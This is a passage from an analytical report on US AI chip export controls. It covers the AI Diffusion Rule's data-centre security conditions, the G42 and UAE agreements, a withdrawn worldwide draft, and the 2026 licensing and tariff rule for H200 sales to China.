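Other conditions were meant to prevent diversion. A validated operator could have no ties to the armed forces of a restricted country, and had to report almost any investment from such a country. It also had to count its chips at each site twice a year. National applicants had to explain how they could show that the chips had not left the country, and BIS suggested measuring how quickly the chips answered a signal from a nearby secure server. A chip that replies within 10 milliseconds cannot be much more than 1,000 kilometres away, since signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second and must go there and back.

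An operator also had to remove from its supply chain any advanced chips and networking equipment made by companies from restricted countries. This protected against hidden back doors, but it also kept Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, out of every validated data centre. An operator therefore could not accept American standards for some of its chips and use Chinese chips for the rest.

Every year, an outside assessor had to certify that the operator met the cybersecurity baseline. The assessor had to be accredited by the FedRAMP programme and to have certified a FedRAMP High cloud provider before. BIS could examine records, visit sites, and withdraw an operator's status in one country or worldwide. This arrangement improved on the supercomputer plans, where a few officials without computer training had to do all the checking. But operators normally choose and pay their own assessors,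 a weakness shared with financial audits. The certificate also covered only the baseline, so BIS had to check the reports on customers, investors and chip numbers itself.

### Comparison with RAND's security levels

RAND, an American research institute, had published a scale for protecting model weights in 2024, in a report called *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each of its five security levels describes the attackers that a developer could probably keep out:

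| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals who take whatever opportunity they find |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state intelligence services in their ordinary operations |
| 5 | The most capable states, when the theft is a top priority |

BIS's conditions did not use this scale, but they seem closest to level 3. They include staff vetting, an insider-threat programme, separate machines and narrow interfaces, which a developer would want as protection against organised criminals and dishonest employees. The output limits are a step towards RAND's advice for defending against stronger attackers, which includes physical limits on how much data can leave. But BIS did not require operators to disconnect the machines holding the weights from outside networks, or to keep the weights encrypted while chips were using them, both of which RAND recommended.

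The defences BIS required were therefore too weak for the threat that worried it. China's and Russia's intelligence services belong at levels 4 and 5, and they could still steal model weights from a data centre that met every requirement.

BIS may have had little choice but to rely on FedRAMP High, which assessors could already certify. New America's *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that policymakers had mostly treated AI data centres as ordinary data centres, with no separate cybersecurity requirements. No one had an audit procedure for RAND's level 4, so requiring it would have brought back the problem of a condition too vague to certify.

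### Was any of it a safety condition?

In *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security promised chips and models to those who accepted "safety and security mitigations". But the rule contained no safety condition. None of the 19 paragraphs required anyone to test a model for dangerous capabilities, report the results or delay a release.

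A few provisions came close to being safety standards. Validated operators had to make sure that nobody used the chips for censorship, unlawful surveillance or other human rights abuses. This condition limited how people used AI, so an operator could meet it while running a model capable of helping someone design a biological weapon. Operators also needed permission to train a model above the weights threshold outside the United States and the 18 allied countries. This restriction applied however carefully the model had been tested, because its purpose was to keep the most advanced training in friendly countries.

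BIS compared models' capabilities, using standard benchmarks, only to decide which weights to control. A closed model was exempt if training it had taken less computation than would be needed to match the best openly published model. As open models improved, the threshold for control would have risen.

A sentence at the end of the security conditions exempts the deliberate publication of weights. If a developer had trained a model that could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, theft of the weights would have revealed a breach of the conditions, but the developer could have posted the same weights on the internet without breaching any of them.

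This fits badly with the reasons BIS gave. BIS warned that AI models might help non-experts make chemical and biological weapons, and quoted a presidential memorandum saying that harm could occur "even without malicious intent". A requirement to test for those dangers would have followed naturally, and the export control statute would probably have allowed it, but BIS chose instead to keep the models away from hostile states.

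### What compliance was worth

Large buyers had much to gain from validation. The allowance of a national validated end user rose each quarter, from about 40,000 H100s at first to 100,000 at the end of 2025, and then faster, to 320,000 at the start of 2027. That final figure is 6.4 times the cap that all the unvalidated buyers in a middle-tier country had to share. To qualify, however, a middle-tier company needed an arrangement between its government and Washington, which might also have doubled the country cap. In that case, the final allowance would be 3.2 times the cap.

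The allowance was also separate from the country's cap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* gives the example of a company that uses up its country's cap by buying under ordinary licences and then gains national status, after which its purchases no longer count against the cap. Smaller firms in the same country would therefore have had a reason to want the largest buyer to meet the security standards. The rule also didn't limit the number of validated companies, so three in one country could together have held 960,000 H100s on top of the cap if BIS had approved them all.

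The invented figure used earlier was that each controlled chip earns its owner $6,000 more over four years than the best unlicensed alternative. At that rate, even if a company obtained its country's entire cap of 50,000 chips, it would gain $300 million. With 320,000 chips it would gain $1.92 billion, or $1.62 billion more. The earlier example put the cost of securing a 10,000-chip data centre at $45 million. If protecting 32 times as many chips cost 32 times as much, the total would be $1.44 billion, which is still less than the extra gain. If it cost only ten times as much, or $450 million, complying would be worthwhile as long as the rule had more than a 28 per cent chance of surviving.

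Operators could also have delayed most of that spending, because the conditions on baseline security, AI cybersecurity and personnel did not apply until 15 January 2026. Until then, a company only had to certify that it would meet them, so it could have bought 100,000 chips in 2025 before meeting them.

The rule gave smaller operators no such reason to upgrade. The operator in the earlier example that wanted 2,000 chips could have imported 1,700 in December and the rest in January without improving its security. This spared the companies least able to pay for upgrades, but it also meant that they did not add to the demand for better security.

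Better security did not raise the limits for universal validated end users. A cloud company that reached RAND's level 4 would still have been limited to 7 per cent per country, because the limit was meant to keep most computing power in the United States and allied countries.

### The dispute over the rule

On the day the rule came out, Nvidia complained that officials had drafted it in secret, that it would weaken American competitiveness, and that it controlled technology already common in gaming computers. The last complaint was largely wrong, because an exception in the operative text lets exporters send chips not designed or marketed for data centres to every country outside the restricted group. The complaint about the drafting process had more merit. BIS issued the rule in near-final form and invited comments afterwards, although the White House pointed to ten months of talks with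 companies, members of Congress and foreign governments. The Federal Register (2025) listed 67 comments when the comment period closed.

The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association whose members include large American technology companies, had asked the government not to rush out the rule before the change of president. It predicted that arbitrary limits on sales abroad would give markets to foreign competitors. National Law Review described BIS as "unfazed" by such warnings.

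The strength of this objection depends on what a refused buyer could have bought instead. In early 2025 Chinese companies had trouble making enough AI chips even for customers at home, so the immediate loss would probably have been small. The loss might have grown over several years, because caps that limited purchases in every middle-tier country would have given a rival a reliable set of customers. The ban on Chinese equipment in validated data centres would have kept the most valuable customers with American suppliers, but only if BIS approved applications quickly.

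Middle-tier governments objected mainly to being placed in that tier. Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were among the 18, so a French cloud company that moved its servers from Paris to Warsaw would have taken them out of the exempt zone, even though both cities are in the EU's single market. Two members of the European Commission, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, protested that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The White House said that it had favoured places with strong protection for technology and interests close to America's. Yet the operative text included no procedure for other countries to join the list. Poland could have doubled its cap, but it had no way to qualify for the same treatment as France, however well it guarded its data centres.

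The officials behind the rule were mainly concerned with where the chips would be located. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said that the rule would keep the infrastructure for training the most advanced models in the United States and closely allied countries. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, argued that it would protect the technology while continuing to share its benefits. Officials could also claim that the rule made chips easier for many buyers to obtain, since universities and hospitals in countries that already needed a licence would no longer have to apply for one for small orders.

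Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, supported the rule in April 2025 but wanted changes. It proposed letting middle-tier countries with secure data centres obtain more chips through agreements between governments, which would have tied the number of chips more closely to security. It also wanted a lower limit for unlicensed orders, because smugglers could split their orders among separate companies. Ten unconnected shell companies could have imported 17,000 H100s a year without a licence. It also asked for more money for enforcement. Both Nvidia and Anthropic had an interest in the outcome. Nvidia sells chips to the countries that faced caps, and Anthropic trains its models mostly in the United States and would have faced fewer well-equipped foreign rivals under the rule.

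The security conditions attracted much less criticism than the caps and did not depend on them. BIS could have licensed any number of chips to any data centre that met the standards, much as its 2024 programme did. But a cap gives operators more reason to meet standards that let them exceed it, and the administration wanted to control where computing power went as well as how well operators guarded it.

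### Preparation before May 2025

Officials added codes for universal and national validated end users to the electronic system in which exporters declare their shipments (*New BIS License Types*, 2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also put up a dashboard to compare licensed chips with each country's cap. Its *Advanced Compute Resources* page shows an update on 10 February, three weeks into the new administration.

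Coalfire, which sells cloud security assessments, published a guide to the validated end-user requirements. Such firms should notice new demand early, because the rule obliged operators to hire an accredited assessor every year. But a guide takes little work to write and also serves as advertising, so it is not evidence that assessors hired staff or that an operator rebuilt a server room. New America's finding suggests that standards bodies had still not produced a dedicated security standard for AI data centres later in 2025.

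Companies had good reason to wait. When the rule appeared, its expensive conditions would not take effect for a year, and a new president was to take office within a week. Those conditions were still eight months away when BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The list of conditions nevertheless stayed in the regulations, as CustomsMobile's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* showed in August 2026. By then US officials were negotiating security terms directly with individual governments, especially in the Gulf.

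## The Gulf agreements and the withdrawn worldwide draft

G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, negotiated its own terms for access to American technology nine months before the AI Diffusion Rule came out. After the Trump administration abandoned the rule, it relied on similar agreements to set conditions on large chip sales to the Gulf. Each agreement covered particular buyers, and the governments published only a small part of the terms.

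### Microsoft's investment in G42

G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). American officials worried that China could obtain US technology through the company's Chinese partners. In late 2023 G42 announced that it was cutting those ties and selling its Chinese investments, according to Middle East AI News' *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42*. CoinGape's *UAE's Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies* reports that G42 gave up its Huawei equipment and a stake in ByteDance, TikTok's owner. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board.

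Microsoft and G42 also signed an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement". Despite its name, the agreement was between the two companies, which drew it up in close consultation with both governments, according to Microsoft (2024). It sets binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*.

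"Responsible AI" is the closest the Gulf arrangements come to a safety condition, but the descriptions of them don't specify which tests a model has to pass or what happens if it fails. G42 has published a Frontier AI Safety Framework, under which a board oversees safety protocols for its models. G42 presents the framework as its own commitment, and the Commerce Department mentioned only security and reporting when it later approved chips for the company.

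A private contract can apply in places where an export licence cannot. Microsoft has to obey US export law, and it could hold G42 to the terms through the contract, its seat on G42's board and their shared infrastructure. However, Microsoft also wanted to do business with G42, which gave it a reason to supervise G42 leniently.

### The agreement of May 2025

On 15 May 2025, two days after the Commerce Department stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, the presidents of the United States and the United Arab Emirates unveiled plans for a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. It would draw 5 gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors, and G42 would build it, starting with 1 gigawatt. The Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes the computing power as reserved for large American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers.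 The two governments would also work together on stronger know-your-customer checks. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that American companies would operate the data centres. He later wrote that the United States would authorise only operators it had approved. His examples, quoted in The National (2025), included Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

These conditions were mostly meant to prevent chips from being diverted, as was the UAE's promise to bring its national security regulations closer to those of the US. The UAE also promised to invest in, build or finance US data centres "at least as large and as powerful" as those in the UAE, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025).

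Such a duty to invest most resembles the Diffusion Rule's limits on where companies could put their computing power. It is not a condition on diversion, security or safety. If the UAE has to pay for a gigawatt in America for every gigawatt in Abu Dhabi, the United States at least keeps pace. But the White House set no deadline, and the UAE could meet the condition by financing data centres that American companies would have built anyway.

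David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, argued that a security agreement and a "trust but verify" approach would easily deal with diversion. He said AI hardware is too bulky to smuggle like diamonds in a briefcase. His point holds for whole racks of servers, which an inspector can count, but not for a Chinese customer who rents the chips over a network or a thief who copies model weights. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, worried instead that the Gulf deals could undermine efforts to build AI in America.

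### The licences and the chips

American companies such as Oracle got the first licences, after the UAE agreed to invest an unspecified amount in the United States. G42 was still waiting for approval and hoped that its security measures would persuade the Commerce Department, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*.

On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. G42's chief executive said that his company had spent more than two years earning American trust. Humain, a much younger company, received the same allowance. Its private terms may have been stricter, but an outsider could not tell whether G42's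 longer effort had earned it anything extra.

| Subject | Announced | Not announced |
|---|---|---|
| Security | "Rigorous" requirements for both companies | The standard a data centre must meet |
| Customers | In the UAE, American cloud companies and approved providers | How a provider wins approval |
| Reporting | A duty on both companies | What they report, and how often |
| Investment | US data centres to match those in the UAE | The deadline and the method of comparison |

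By Nvidia's published speeds, a GB300 is roughly two and a half times as fast as an H100 at 8 bits, so each approval was equivalent to about 88,000 H100s. Under the Diffusion Rule, all the ordinary licensed buyers in the UAE would have shared 50,000 until the end of 2027, while a validated company could have had 100,000 by the end of 2025. Each approval was therefore large by the old rule's standards, but small compared with the 500,000 Nvidia chips a year that the press had expected the UAE to get, a figure repeated in MEED's *US and UAE agree 5GW artificial intelligence campus*.

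Deliveries are harder to count. According to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026), the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced on 8 May 2026 that the "first batch" of chips had arrived and more was on the way, but he gave no number. The embassy's later account of the partnership doesn't give one either.

The size of the campus gave Washington leverage. If each GB300 needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, then 35,000 chips use 70 megawatts and the full campus could power 2.5 million. G42's chief executive expected to add 200 to 500 megawatts every quarter after the first 200, according to Il Denaro's *Tecnologia, per il campus di Abu Dhabi arrivano i chip di IA*. That would require 100,000 to 250,000 chips a quarter. The American operators' licences would cover some of them, but G42 would soon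 have needed permission for more.

G42 could not easily turn to suppliers outside the United States. It was also buying from AMD and Cerebras, but both are American too, and Al Otaiba said his country was "not hedging". This dependence also carries a commercial risk. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reported that in November 2026 turmoil at Nvidia threatened to complicate the region's plans.

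### What G42 built to qualify

G42 houses its American chips in what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, with access controls for buildings and networks, staff screening, continuous monitoring, and measures to keep the regulated systems separate. The controls follow the "principles" of NIST 800-53, the federal catalogue that the Diffusion Rule also used. But the rule required a specific baseline and a yearly assessment by an accredited outside assessor, and G42 mentions neither in its description. In its announcement of the November licence, G42 mentions approval under BIS guidelines.

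Other evidence suggests that the environment exists. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reports that the State Department called it "already operational" in a statement about a March 2026 meeting.

G42 also promised a "common operating picture", a shared display that would let American officials see where the chips are, who controls them and who is using them. It would include cryptographic tracking of tokens, the small pieces of text a language model reads and writes. If it worked, officials could monitor continuously for improper access, whereas the Diffusion Rule required operators to count their chips only twice a year.

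Accounts of its progress conflict. In November 2025 G42 wrote that its licence built on a common operating picture developed by the two countries, but in February 2026 it announced only that it intended to develop one. The State Department, in its statement on the March meeting, said G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" the idea. The embassy now calls the system a pilot but writes as though it already tracks every token. The most cautious reading is that by the spring of 2026 G42 had a secure environment and a tracking system at some stage of testing.

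The G42 case is the best available evidence that a condition on chips can create demand for security. Semafor reports that G42's frameworks were "built specifically to meet and exceed license conditions". Khaleej Times' *UAE a 'great American ally', says US official* (2026) reports that the November approval depended on the secure environment. G42 had also replaced Chinese equipment and sold investments before it had any guarantee of chips.

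But the evidence concerns one buyer, which is backed by a government and expecting an unusually large order. G42 hopes its framework will become a blueprint for members of Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains. The UAE joined the group in January 2026. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, called the tracking plan a pilot for a potential model "on a voluntary basis" (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*). Neither G42 nor the embassy names another company that has adopted it.

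### A list of approved companies replaces the licences

In July 2026 BIS removed the licence requirement for some buyers in the UAE. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) names G42, its cloud company Core42, and eight American companies with their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, also qualify. Other buyers still need a licence but can ask to join the list. The commerce secretary decides within 30 days, in consultation with the secretary of state and the national security adviser. The Departments of Defense and Energy, which helped to review data centres under the 2024 validated end-user programme, have no stated role.

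The rule sets no security standard for data centres and no limit on the number of chips. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, a note from the law firm Skadden by Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026), points out that the rule keeps the general bans on forbidden users and uses and requires every end user to be on the list. But a shipment without a licence cannot carry licence conditions. G42 may still have duties under its earlier licences and under the agreements with Microsoft and between the governments, but the public rule no longer makes the next shipment depend on G42 meeting them.

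G42's own status ends on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. Under the rule's preamble, G42 and Core42 must apply for renewal if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by then. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that export control experts had never seen such a clause and did not know what would satisfy it. Incorporation in an American state might be enough, or G42 might have to sell a majority of its shares. The part of the rule that sets the expiry date doesn't mention becoming a U.S. company.

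Even so, the clause seems to have affected G42. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the company had held talks about selling a majority stake to American firms. CoinGape linked the talks to G42's wish for chips after April 2027. G42 is a national champion, and its willingness to consider giving up Emirati control shows how much it values access to chips. But American ownership alone would not make its data centres harder to break into. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access is also relevant to the UAE's status.

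### The worldwide draft of March 2026

Meanwhile US officials had been working on conditions for the rest of the world. Their draft would have required American permission for virtually all exports of AI chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). The draft would have set the terms mainly by the size of the order, whereas the Diffusion Rule had exempted close allies from most restrictions.

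Reuters' *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* describes a document with thresholds at 100,000 and 200,000 chips. 3DTested, a minor hardware site, adds a step at 1,000 GB300s and more detail about inspections. The two accounts mostly fit together:

| Size of order | Reported terms |
|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 GB300s | Faster approval |
| Medium-sized orders | Permission to apply for a licence, disclosure of the operator's business and site inspections by US officials |
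| Up to 100,000 chips | Assurances from the buyer's government to the United States |
| 200,000 chips or more | Investment in US data centres or security guarantees |

Read literally, the Reuters account implies that even the smallest orders would have needed government assurances. That would defeat the purpose of fast approval, so the requirement probably began above 1,000 chips. Neither account gives separate terms for orders between 100,000 and 200,000 chips, which may have counted as medium-sized. 3DTested applies the top step to a single organisation's chips in one country.

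Most of these terms resembled those the UAE had accepted. The government assurances would have revived the Cold War import certificate. Inspections would have let officials check a security condition on site, although the accounts name no standard for them to apply. The top step called for investment in America or security guarantees, and the "or" is ambiguous. If the buyer could choose, a rich country could have avoided the security condition by investing. The final rule might have demanded both if officials were still deciding between the two requirements.

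A government website listed the draft rule as under review on 26 February 2026, and the Commerce Department withdrew it on 13 March. An official said that it had always been a draft and that all discussions had been preliminary. A former official told Reuters that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration over how to lead the world in AI while protecting national security (Freifeld, 2026). Buyers and suppliers had heard about the proposed terms only about a week before the withdrawal, which was too little time to plan a data centre around them.

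Without the draft, the US government had no licence to attach conditions to in much of the world. In its July rule, BIS confirmed that it was enforcing the worldwide licence requirement only for certain countries of concern, companies with headquarters or parents in the restricted countries, and unlisted buyers in the UAE.

### Export packages and tests for models

The US government can also attach conditions to its help with a sale. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, data-centre services, models and applications for foreign buyers, and the government can support the packages it selects with loans and other financing. Each package must include measures to secure its models and systems. This requirement applies even when the buyer is in a country where BIS requires no licence.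 But buyers who can pay without American financing can order the chips alone, and the richest buyers, including those in the Gulf, need that financing least.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposed bundling exports with tools for evaluating models. A country could then check a model for dangerous capabilities without developing its own tests. This would make a safety condition easier to meet, which matters because few governments have the necessary staff. The tools alone would not oblige anyone to run the tests or hold back a model that failed, so the exporting government would still have to write that duty into a licence, a loan or an agreement with the buyer's government.

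### Secret terms and other buyers

Suppliers can do even less with secret terms than with vague ones. A data-centre company in Kenya or Brazil knows that G42 obtained chips, but it cannot tell which security measures mattered or how many would be enough. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) therefore raised the idea of publicising the requirements as part of a clear plan for chip exports to the Gulf. G42's own account of its compliance helps a little, but it leaves out the point at which officials would have refused to approve the chips.

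Investment demands may also limit how much security a government can require. In the earlier invented example, the large operator gained $60 million from a licence and spent $45 million on security, leaving $15 million. An investment demand with a net cost of $20 million would make the deal unprofitable, so the government would have to relax one of its demands. This problem is smaller for a Gulf state, which has plenty of capital and may earn a good return on American data centres.

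Officials' limited attention may matter more than money. When BIS relaxed the rules in July 2026, it cited the UAE's export controls, its military cooperation against Iran and its investments in America. G42 emphasised the work that had gone into protecting the technology, but BIS did not say how much weight it gave each reason. A timeline by Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee lists chip decisions alongside Emirati investments, including a $2 billion deal with World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company linked to President Trump. The timeline comes from political opponents and shows that the events came close together, not that one caused the other. Still, when so many interests enter one negotiation, a supplier cannot tell whether better security or a larger investment will get the next buyer its chips.

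Tailored terms have advantages. Officials can ask more of a buyer they distrust, and the plan to track G42's computing went further than anything in the Diffusion Rule. US officials could also press G42 about particular Chinese suppliers, which a general rule might not have covered. The argument that tailored terms are faster is weaker. G42 got its licence six months after the UAE agreement, and almost six more months passed before the ambassador announced the first delivery. Under the Diffusion Rule, BIS had aimed to decide on applications for universal validated end user status within 30 days. But that rule was never enforced and the 2026 draft never took effect, while the slower negotiations led to a secure facility that the State Department considered operational.

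The US government could keep much of this flexibility and still publish a minimum standard, negotiating only the extra conditions for riskier buyers. Auditors and equipment makers could then prepare for the minimum without seeing the confidential terms. The Diffusion Rule's unused list of security conditions could have served as that minimum.

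## The January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China

US officials published their terms for chip sales to China, unlike most of their terms for the Gulf. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the money. The H200 was by then a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Nvidia still could not sell to China. On 13 January 2026 BIS released a rule with the conditions for H200 sales, and a day later Trump imposed a tariff to collect the government's share.

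### From presumed denial to case-by-case review

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaces a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for applicants who supply nine certifications. Officials can still refuse an application that meets every condition.

The change applies only to chips shipped from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes denial for chips shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan, and for chips sent to a Chinese company's data centre in a third country. McGuire calls the second restriction "a double-edged sword" in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The restriction stops Chinese companies from using American chips to compete with American cloud providers abroad, but it also ensures that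 all the chips are used in China.

### What an applicant must show

A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory speed is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X meet both limits. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so a new chip designed for China to fall just under the limits would not qualify.

| Condition | What the applicant certifies or supplies | Who could check it |
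|---|---|---|
| Performance | The chip's specifications | An independent laboratory |
| Volume | Sales to China and Macau of at most half the US total for the same chip | BIS, from sales records |
| US supply | No delay to American orders and no factory capacity taken from American buyers | Customers kept waiting, or someone with the factories' order books |
| End use | No military, intelligence or weapons users, in person or over a network | Someone with access to the buyer's records |
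| KYC | A description of how the buyer screens its own customers | The same |
| Remote users | A list of intended cloud customers from China, Russia and six other places | The same |
| Models | Limits on passing on what cloud customers train | The same |
| Site security | A description of the buyer's physical security | An inspector at the data centre |

The ninth certification names the laboratory. The conditions on volume and supply protect American buyers and the US lead in computing power. They are not diversion, security or safety conditions, and neither is the investment demanded of the UAE.

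BIS measures volume in TPP, which for a single model of chip is the same as counting units. All American purchases since the chip's launch count towards the total. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another think tank, estimated that Nvidia had sold 2 million H200s, 85 per cent of them for use in the United States. Half of those 1.7 million chips is 850,000. Including AMD's chips brings this to the equivalent of almost 900,000 H200s. McGuire, who estimated about 1 million H200s, seems to have assumed that American customers had bought all 2 million.

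The supply condition is harder to meet honestly. The H200 uses the same TSMC process as the better Blackwell chips, and TSMC's chief executive had described advanced capacity as "about three times short" of demand. SK Hynix, the largest maker of the fast memory that AI chips need, had sold out through 2026. CNAS therefore thought no exporter could credibly promise that making extra chips for China would not reduce the supply to American customers. An exporter could more easily make that promise for chips already in a warehouse.

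The diversion conditions also cover models trained on the chips. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that neither the buyer nor its cloud customers will pass on the weights of these models to anyone not named on the licence, unless BIS agrees. Military users may not have remote access to the models. Read literally, this would stop Alibaba, which runs a large cloud business, from publishing the weights of a model it had trained on H200s. The January rule has no exception for publication like the one in the AI Diffusion Rule, and it does not make BIS's permission depend on whether the model is safe.

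The security condition is much less detailed than those in the Diffusion Rule. The applicant must describe the site's physical security, and BIS sets no standard for it. Officials might reject a poor description, but a supplier of secure equipment can't tell from the rule what to build.

### A tariff in place of an export tax

The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but CNAS pointed out that the laboratory test offers a possible way around this. The test must take place in the United States, so a chip made in Taiwan must first be imported, and the government can tax imports.

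The presidential proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026) sets the tariff at 25 per cent of the chip's value. It exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups and several other domestic uses. It also rules out drawback, a refund of duty that importers can often claim when they re-export goods.

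An H200 bound for a Chinese cloud company goes through these steps:

1. Nvidia applies for a licence, attaching its certifications and the information it has collected from the buyer. BIS and other agencies decide whether to approve the sale.
2. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan, and Nvidia or another importer brings it into the United States.
3. The importer pays the tariff. On a chip worth $30,000, that is $7,500.
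4. A laboratory chooses a sample from the batch and measures its performance. The H200 in question may not be in the sample.
5. Nvidia sends the laboratory's certificate to BIS and ships the chip to China.
6. Chinese customs officers decide whether to let it in.
7. The buyer installs the chip and is supposed to keep forbidden users away from it.

The $30,000 price follows from an estimate in *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* (2026), by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. IAPS estimated that the tariff would raise at most $6.75 billion, on about 900,000 chips. It compared this with annual federal tax revenue of $5.23 trillion and warned that courts might reject the arrangement. But Nvidia and AMD, the companies best placed to sue, gain from being able to sell to China at all.

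The tariff applies to chips within two narrow performance ranges, one containing the H200 and the other the MI325X. The older H100 qualifies for case-by-case review but lies outside both ranges, so an exporter could sell it to China without paying the tariff. CNAS and IAPS both expected officials to license only chips subject to the tariff. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) points out that the wording also covers chips that pass through the United States on their way to other foreign customers.

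### What the laboratory tests

The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee, and not be controlled by a company from a restricted country. BIS can disqualify it at any time for any reason, and any exporter using it must then find another before BIS will resume case-by-case review.

The rule requires the laboratory to confirm that the exporter has accurately described the chip's technical capabilities and functions, including its TPP, memory speed, memory capacity and the speed of its connections to other chips. The laboratory could also look for tampering or hidden functions, but the rule does not require it to. Summaries of the rule, such as Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), often describe the test more broadly as one of performance and security.

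The test can catch an exporter who passes off a powerful chip as a weaker one, but it cannot show where the chip ends up, who rents it or whether the models later trained on it are safe. A safety condition would need a second test months or years later and a requirement that the buyer report the result. The rule mentions safety only in a general description of what testing laboratories do.

### Approvals and deliveries

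In November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the export control statute to publish licensing records covering December 2025 to May 2026. Exporters had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

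Nvidia had permission to ship 75,000 H200s to each of Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026). AMD could ship about as many chips to a ByteDance subsidiary, a Tencent subsidiary and the ride-hailing company DiDi. The repeated figure suggests that officials were limiting how many chips each supplier could sell to each buyer, although the published rule contains no such limit.

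AMD's approvals are hard to reconcile with the volume limit. CNAS estimated that AMD had sold MI325Xs equivalent to 97,000 H200s worldwide. If 85 per cent went to American users, the limit would have allowed AMD to sell China the equivalent of about 41,000 H200s, but its three approvals cover about 225,000 chips. AMD may have sold far more in the United States than CNAS estimated, or the approvals may have covered another model. If neither is true, officials approved several times more than the rule allows.

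Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that the four Chinese companies the committee highlighted are all on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged military backing. This did not disqualify them, because the January rule does not refer to that list. The rule excludes military end users, as the EAR define them, and companies on BIS's Entity List.

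The records marked these approved orders as not shipped. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent only in August. By November, several Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. About 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports, according to unnamed sources in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

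The trade appears smaller in Nvidia's accounts. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the three months to 25 October and then stopped shipping them. Nvidia gave no reason. The $2.4 billion covers the whole Hopper family, including the H200. At $30,000 each, it would pay for about 80,000 chips, whereas 600,000 would cost $18 billion. Both figures can be right only if Nvidia sold most of the Hong Kong stock in earlier quarters or had not yet recorded the sales. Either way, probably only tens of thousands of licensed H200s had reached mainland data centres by late 2026, out of hundreds of thousands that Washington had approved.

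### Is the rule coherent, and can BIS enforce it?

McGuire calls the rule "strategically incoherent" because it treats the sales as dangerous but creates a way to make them. The conditions would block most or all exports if officials applied them strictly, and would protect nothing if officials applied them loosely. The approvals suggest that officials applied at least the supply condition loosely, since they accepted promises about hundreds of thousands of chips when memory and factory space were scarce.

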